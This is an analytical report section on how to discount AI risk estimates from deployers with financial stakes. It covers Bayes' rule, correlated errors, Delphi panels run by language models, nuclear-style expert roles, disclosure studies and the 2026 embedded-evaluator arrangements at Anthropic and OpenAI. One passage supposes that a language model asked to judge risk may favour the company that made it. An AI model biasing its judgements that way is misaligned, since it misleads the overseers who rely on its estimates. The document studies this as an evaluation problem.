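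Knowledge and bias affect such data differently. A reviewer who can recognise quality raises the chances of good applications and lowers those of weak ones, while a reviewer who simply likes the field raises the chances of both. Li found evidence of both effects. Well-connected applicants might just be better scientists, so she compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence. Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality.

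The same approach could work for deployers. Inside knowledge would make part-owners' risk estimates follow the true risks more closely, while financial interest would lower their estimates for safe and unsafe systems alike. But the approach would require reliable accident rates for many deployers, and only a few companies both deploy a developer's models and own a large part of the developer.

### How much to discount a reassuring answer

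If an elicitor can guess how often a stake changes an answer, Bayes' rule shows how much to discount the answer. Suppose that 20% of systems of a certain kind are unsafe, and that an interested deployer calls 98% of the safe systems and 70% of the unsafe ones "safe". Suppose also that an independent judge, who has no stake but makes mistakes, calls 90% of the safe systems and 30% of the unsafe ones "safe".

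Out of 1,000 systems, 800 are safe and 200 unsafe. Interested deployers would call 784 of the safe ones and 140 of the unsafe ones "safe". A system they call "safe" therefore has a 140 ÷ 924, or about 15%, chance of being unsafe, not much lower than the 20% before they answered. They would warn about 16 safe systems and 60 unsafe ones, so a system they warn about has a 60 ÷ 76, or about 79%, chance of being unsafe. For the independent judge, the same calculation gives about 8% after "safe" and 64% after a warning.

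A warning from an interested deployer is stronger evidence than one from an independent judge, because the deployer rarely warns about a safe system. The deployer still isn't the better judge, since it warns about only 60 of the 200 unsafe systems, while the independent judge warns about 140. The next table shows the effect of errors in the assumed rates.

| Respondent | Says "safe" if safe | Says "safe" if unsafe | Risk after "safe" | Risk after a warning |
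|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 90% | 30% | 8% | 64% |
| Interested deployer | 98% | 70% | 15% | 79% |
| Interested, hides more | 98% | 90% | 19% | 56% |
| Interested, hides less | 98% | 50% | 11% | 86% |
| Interested, more false warnings | 90% | 70% | 16% | 43% |

In all four versions, an interested deployer's reassurance is weaker evidence than the independent judge's. The strength of a warning as evidence depends much more on the assumptions. If interested deployers warned about 10% of safe systems instead of 2%, the risk after a warning would fall from 79% to 43%. Some deployers have reasons to exaggerate, such as a negotiation over price or a competing product. An elicitor should therefore work out which answer would benefit the deployer before treating a warning as an admission.

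The effect of a deployer's answer also depends on how common unsafe systems are. If only 5% of such systems were unsafe, an answer of "safe" from the original interested deployer would lower the estimated risk to about 4%, and a warning would raise it to 44%.

Better rates would have to come from past answers. In *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) describe a technique that fits a statistical model to an expert's past errors, using estimates whose true values are now known, and then adjusts the expert's new estimates. They point out that this is impossible without such data, which are usually missing for rare accidents. They also note that a company will probably change a security system after a breach, so earlier estimates may no longer apply. AI developers update their models often, so a correction based on answers about last year's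 model may be wrong for this year's. Deployers who know their answers will be corrected may also change them to compensate.

### Ten respondents who count as two

Asking more people helps less if they make the same mistakes. If every pair of n respondents has errors with correlation r, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent respondents:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten respondents count as about 1.8 independent respondents (10 ÷ 5.5). Survey statisticians call the denominator, here 5.5, the design effect. At the same correlation, a hundred respondents would count as 1.98, and no number of respondents would count as more than two. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that this problem can be severe and that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly.

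A correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but deployers have plenty of reasons to make the same mistakes. They may all rely on the developer's safety report, for example, or talk to the same account manager.

Correlated errors also make a panel's average look more precise than it is. Suppose each respondent's error is typically four percentage points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ten answers would typically differ from their average by about 2.8 points. An analyst who treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.9 points for the average, but the true figure is 3.0.

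It helps to choose respondents who rely on different sources. If five of ten respondents were cloud companies and five were hospitals, and errors were correlated at 0.5 within each group but not between them, the ten would count as 3.3 independent respondents.

These calculations leave out shared bias, which averaging can't remove. If the ten respondents whose average had a standard error of 3.0 points also each lowered their estimate by three points, the typical error of that average would be √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, compared with four points for a single respondent without the bias.

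### Excluding, weighting or reporting separately

An elicitor can leave out respondents who have a stake, give their answers less weight, or publish their answers separately. All three options require knowing who has a stake. Hanea and Nane describe a consent form in which participants disclose conflicts of interest before the elicitation starts.

Leaving people out removes their knowledge along with their bias. In the working paper version of *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li estimated that ignoring reviewers' connections to applicants' fields would reduce the quality of the research funded by 2% to 3%. The published version (Li, 2017) concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias, which is not a large margin. A holding worth billions is also a much greater temptation than a grant reviewer's fondness for a field, so it may still be right to exclude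 a major investor from the final estimate. The investor's engineers could then supply logs and explain known faults.

Weighting keeps everyone in the panel, but an arbitrary weight only reduces the bias. Suppose five part-owners say 3% and five customers say 5%. The plain average is 4%, and halving the part-owners' weight raises it to only 4.3%. If the customers are right, two-thirds of the original error remains.

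Cooke's weights could make the problem worse. A part-owner with good technical information might do best on neutral calibration questions and so receive the most weight on the question where its stake matters. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, one version of the method gave all the weight to a single expert. If that expert worked for a part-owner, the panel's answer would be the part-owner's answer.

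It is usually best to publish the answers by group. Readers who see that five customers averaged 5% and five part-owners averaged 3% can tell that the groups disagree, which an overall average of 4% would hide. The elicitor can do this without knowing the size of the bias, and can also add a corrected estimate with its assumptions stated. However, averages for small groups can expose individual answers, so the elicitor may have to combine some groups or publish only a range.

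### Language models as a comparison group

Language models own no shares, and an elicitor can give them the same evidence as the deployers. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested Delphi panels in which one model plays all five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer.

Lorenz and Fritz first asked the panels to predict how well AI agents had scored on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the scores of other agents. Panels that used GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. But the ranges they gave were too narrow, and contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

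They then repeated three human studies, including the Cybench pilot and the ransomware study that tested the same methods on AI risk. In the pilot, the two groups of human experts differed by an average of 17 points. GPT-5.1 differed from one of the groups by five points, and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13. Nobody knows the true values, so agreement with people is modest evidence of accuracy, but it suggests the models' answers are reasonable.

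The ransomware study shows how easily a different interpretation of a question can look like bias. Both model panels gave surprisingly low figures for the size of a ransom. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the ransom by the chance that a victim pays, which was not the intended reading. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's figures were within 6% of the human median.

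A panel of five simulated experts is much less diverse than it looks. In the ransomware study, the answers of different experts played by the same model initially differed by 2.4 points, while those of the same expert played by different models differed by 4.8. After the feedback round, the differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. An elicitor who wants independent opinions should therefore use models from several companies instead of adding more simulated experts played by one model.

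Playing a role may also introduce a bias. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) had a language model assess the risks of three imaginary AI systems for different stakeholders, such as surgeons, patients and fraud analysts. For a fraud detection system, at least two of the eight stakeholders disagreed about 20 of the 30 possible risks. For a medical system, stakeholders disagreed about 10 of 47. But another model had invented the stakeholders, so these figures show how models portray such people, and real surgeons may judge differently. Yadav and colleagues also cite research in which assigned identities led models to reason towards conclusions that suited those identities. A model asked to play an investor might thus produce a caricature of one. The caricature could help an elicitor think of questions on which investors and customers may disagree, but it can't measure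 how much a real investor's role biases their answers.

A model may also favour the company that made it. GPT-5.1 may not be a neutral judge of an OpenAI system, and a competitor's model might be biased the other way. Lorenz and Fritz did not test for this, but when they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, their panels' predictions largely stopped tracking the real scores. Using background knowledge about named products is sensible, but it also means that a bias for or against a particular company could affect the estimate.

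An elicitor can test for such favouritism with a vignette experiment, which is far cheaper to run with models than with people. The elicitor gives several models the same log, changes only the developer's name, and repeats the question many times. If a model estimates a lower risk whenever the log names its own developer, the elicitor can exclude that model or remove the names. However, removing the names would also prevent the models from using some of the knowledge that made their estimates accurate.

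Even an unbiased panel of models could only show what someone should conclude from the evidence the panel was given. If the bank reports a 1% risk and the panel's estimate from the same log is 4%, the elicitor has good reason to ask the bank why. The bank's stake in the answer may have lowered its figure, or the bank may know something that isn't in the log.

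## Designing the elicitation

An elicitor who finds a gap like that after the interviews can only guess at its cause. Decisions made beforehand can rule out some explanations. Most of these decisions are about who pays, who picks the respondents, who asks the questions and who publishes the answers.

### Who pays and who answers

Whoever commissions a study usually writes the questions, and a question can favour one side even if every answer is true. A developer might ask its resellers how satisfied customers are with the model's safety, whereas a regulator would ask how many payments went wrong. The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that who pays matters, although it also changed three other things. A regulator, or a fund that many companies pay into, is therefore a better sponsor than the developer or one of its owners. A fund takes time to set up. Its contributors may also all want favourable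 results, so they should have no say in who does the work.

The next choice is who picks the respondents. Suppose ten engineers at a cloud company put a risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, up to 10%. Over many random draws, groups of three would average 5.5%. If the company nominates the three most optimistic engineers, their average is 2%, even though all three answer honestly. Random selection avoids this problem, but the elicitor needs a staff list, which the company may not want to provide.

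People in different jobs know different things, so the elicitor shouldn't ask them all the same questions.

| Who | What they know best | What to ask them | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Faults, near misses and workarounds | Counts, examples and probabilities for their own system | They may fear blame, and they see only their part of the work |
| Safety and risk staff | Incidents across the company and how well its controls work | Probabilities | They may add a safety margin or want a larger budget |
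| Procurement staff | Contract terms and promised repairs | What the developer promised and which losses it covers | They chose the system |
| Investment arm | The size and terms of the holding | The company's stake | They want the shares to rise |

A single questionnaire addressed to the company is cheaper, but lawyers will probably edit the answer. The result is then the company's official position, which may differ from what any of its staff believe.

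### What to ask, and in what order

It makes sense to ask for facts first, then probabilities, and only then whether the risk is acceptable. A bank that has just argued that the savings from an AI system justify its risk has a reason to give a low estimate of that risk in its next answer. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane et al., 2000) reports a related effect. People who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits tended to judge its risks as lower, although they had read nothing new about the risks. This supports asking about acceptability last, but only indirectly, because the experiment did not vary the order of questions.

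The facts should come from logs where possible. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991), Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve then rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six, apparently because they struggled to think of so many. A clerk asked to list a dozen near misses might likewise conclude that they are rare.

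Respondents who start with the log may forget about failures that it could never record, so the elicitor can ask what the log would miss before asking for a probability.

Only people with no power over the respondent's contracts, pay or licence should see individual answers, as the injuries hidden from Network Rail suggest. This means a regulator can't act on a particular bank's admission, so urgent dangers need an exception that respondents know about in advance.

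Publication rules should also be set before the interviews, because once a sponsor has seen the result, any dispute about confidentiality may really be about the result.

### Using a company's knowledge without letting it decide

Leaving out every deployer with a stake could lose facts that nobody else has. If a model has a fault that affects one payment in 100,000, a bank that makes 20,000 payments a year has only an 18% chance of experiencing it in a given year. A cloud company that hosts the model for 500 such banks could expect about 100 cases in the same year.

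US nuclear regulation has a procedure for a similar problem. The owner of a nuclear plant often pays for the study of how strongly earthquakes could shake it, and a high estimate can force the owner to strengthen the plant. In the 1980s, two large studies, one for the regulator and one by the electricity companies' research institute, gave very different results for the same sites in the eastern US. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), led by Robert Budnitz, looked for a better method and concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997) that the main pitfalls were procedural rather than technical.

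The SSHAC process, for which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since written detailed guidance, gives experts different roles:

- Resource experts supply data and explain its limits, without arguing for a conclusion.
- Proponent experts argue for a particular model and answer questions about it.
- Evaluator experts weigh all the data and models, including those they dislike, and produce a range of defensible answers with a weight for each.

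The more demanding studies include at least three workshops, on the data, the competing models and the evaluators' provisional results. Peer reviewers follow the whole study, so they can object while there is still time to change it. At the end, they write a letter on whether the evaluators considered the full range of views and justified their weights. One person may have several roles, but must make clear which one they are acting in at any moment.

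When the sponsor owns the plant, its staff can supply data and observe the workshops. The sponsor owns the finished report, but the evaluators are responsible for its conclusions and must be able to defend them. The regulator then carries out its own review. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the regulator told plant owners to reassess earthquake hazards, and Pacific Gas and Electric used this process for its Diablo Canyon plant in California.

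The separation isn't complete, because the owner usually still hires the evaluators and reviewers, who may hope for more work from the owner. No experiment seems to have tested whether the roles make estimates more accurate, and the earthquakes that matter are too rare to settle the question. The larger studies can take years and cost millions of dollars.

The roles themselves would be easy to copy. A cloud company's engineers could act as resource experts on the faults they have seen, and as proponents if they think the model is safe. People with no stake would then estimate the probability. This would keep most of the company's knowledge, although the company could still withhold facts, and some of an engineer's skill may be hard to write down.

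### What disclosure of interests achieves

Respondents need to disclose their interests at the start because the elicitor has to know about them before assigning roles. It is less clear how much disclosure helps the people who read the results.

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012), doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. They trusted a trial less if a drug company had paid for it, even if its methods were rigorous. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) found that telling some of a medical journal's reviewers about authors' interests made no measurable difference to their ratings. Readers may therefore respond to a disclosure by discounting good and bad evidence alike, or they may ignore it.

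Disclosure can also make the advice itself worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers had a closer look and suggested a figure. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did.

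Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the incentive, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They therefore earned less than estimators who didn't know about the incentive, while their advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected a discount and tried to cancel it, or because they felt freer to mislead people who had received a warning.

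Later experiments found conditions under which disclosure works better. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could punish a misleading adviser. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and many avoided one if they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, found that disclosure can improve advice where professional norms clearly put the client first.

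A cloud company can't easily remove its conflict of interest by selling billions of dollars' worth of shares before an interview. But it expects to deal with the regulator again, and an inspector can check some of its answers, so the coin experiment may overstate the danger.

Who discloses a conflict of interest also matters. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people can feel pressure to follow advice after an adviser admits a conflict, because refusing looks like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict. The elicitor should therefore take the company's roles from its contracts and tell readers about them directly.

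### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to make many of these choices under outside scrutiny. Both had promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. These evaluators examine a developer rather than question its deployers, but the disputes concerned the same questions: who chooses the evaluator, who pays, whom the evaluator may interview and who controls the report.

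Anthropic first chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company. CNBC reports that Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent and no settled funding system existed, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

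Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Amazon and Google both hold equity in Anthropic, so this rule would bar them from evaluating it.

California has passed laws setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. Such rules can guarantee minimum qualifications, but if companies still choose among the approved firms, the problem seen in Gujarat remains.

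An evaluator that refuses payment can still have other stakes. METR, the non-profit that both companies chose, takes no payment from AI companies. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports METR's disclosure that working with unreleased models and getting free computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Some METR staff also have close friends or partners at such companies. An evaluator with no ties may be hard to find, because only a few dozen organisations do this work.

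METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, also described how such pressure affected their report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, they said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. A cloud company that depends on a developer's goodwill for access to its models would have a similar reason to soften an answer, even if it owned no shares in the developer.

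The right to publish was the most contested point. Anthropic's chief executive had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October because they feared trade secrets would leak. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of the talks.

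Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

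The written terms matter even when both sides behave well. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR (2026) explained that both sides informally understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

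Anthropic announced better terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its approval to publish.

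OpenAI announced its first agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, described the terms of its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends and decides on its requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

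Interviews are more restricted. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One critic, Sydney Von Arx, objected that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. The complaint in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate.

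OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Under the agreements, OpenAI can't redact one of Apollo's findings just because it is unfavourable, as thezvi notes, and Apollo can explain publicly how redactions limit its conclusions. Even so, as with the ten engineers, approved interviewees can all be honest and still give a misleading picture.

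METR's November report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic shows how redaction can keep important evidence from readers. The work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

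In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see this disagreement, but the redactions keep them from judging most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR at least had the right to tell readers about this limitation, and any deployer study should give its elicitor the same right.

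Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI start only in early December, so its terms have yet to face an unwelcome finding.

### A protocol for a cloud company that part-owns a model

Suppose a cloud company owns 15% of an AI developer, hosts the developer's model and resells it to 500 banks as a payment agent. A regulator wants to know how likely the agent is to make at least one unauthorised payment above $10,000 at a typical bank in the next twelve months. A university team runs the study.

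In the table, "tested" means experiments or accuracy checks in another field support the step. "In use" means practitioners rely on the step without such a test, and "reasoned" means the step rests on argument. Nobody has tested the whole protocol on AI deployers.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commission | The regulator pays the team a fixed fee and agrees beforehand that the team will publish whatever it finds. Two peer reviewers join at the start. | Fixed fees from a neutral payer: tested in Gujarat as part of a package. Early peer review: in use in nuclear studies |
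| 2. Record roles | The team lists the company's shares, hosting income, resale income and competing models from its contracts. It asks respondents privately about their own shares and bonuses. | Reasoned |
| 3. Choose respondents | The team draws four engineers and risk staff at random from the company's staff list. For comparison, it draws one payments or risk officer from each of twelve banks with no stake in the developer. | Reasoned |
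| 4. Collect facts | The company and the banks supply logs of blocked and unauthorised payments. An inspector traces a random sample. | Independent checks: tested in Gujarat as part of the same package |
| 5. Ask for first estimates | Respondents answer alone, with no manager or lawyer present. They answer calibration questions, some of them about the agent's faults, and then give a lowest, highest and best estimate with their confidence. | Calibration questions: tested for accuracy, but not for detecting a stake. Separate interviews: reasoned |
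| 6. Share the facts | Everyone receives the same file of facts, without names. The company's engineers can add their case for the model's safety. | In use in nuclear studies |
| 7. Ask for second estimates | Respondents revise their figures, again alone. | In use in the Delphi method and the IDEA protocol |
| 8. Ask about acceptability | The team asks whether the risk is acceptable, and puts the same question to the banks' customers. | Reasoned, with indirect experimental support |
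| 9. Publish | The team reports the results with and without the cloud company's staff. The company and the developer can request redactions of trade secrets and security details, and the team states how these affect its conclusions. | Redaction statements: in use at METR. Separate results: reasoned |

The cloud company can't be anonymous in such a study, but its staff can have some protection. The team could interview twelve employees about routine facts and privately ask only four of them for probabilities, so that managers can't easily tell who gave them. Four people are too few for garbling, in which researchers randomly change some answers so that nobody can be sure what any one person said.

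The next table shows invented average estimates from such a study.

| Respondents | First estimate | After reading the shared facts |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve bank officers | 5% | 7% |
| Four cloud company staff | 3% | 4% |
| All sixteen | 4.5% | 6.25% |

The shared facts raised the bank officers' average estimate by two percentage points, so excluding the company altogether would have left that average lower than they later thought right. The regulator should probably use 7% as its main figure, because it already reflects what the company revealed. If the regulator refuses permission when the estimate is above 6.5%, including the four interested respondents' estimates would reverse its decision.

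The remaining gap of three points could come from interest, trust or knowledge. The team should ask the company's staff for their reasons. If the staff mention a new fact, the team should give it to the bank officers and ask them to estimate again.

The interviews would take about 56 hours, with three hours for each of the sixteen people who give estimates and one for each of the other eight. Tracing payments and agreeing on what counts as a trade secret would probably take much longer.

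If the company refuses to supply a staff list or let its engineers speak alone, the team should go ahead with the banks and publish what it requested and what the company declined, as Transluce has promised to do with its own requests to OpenAI.
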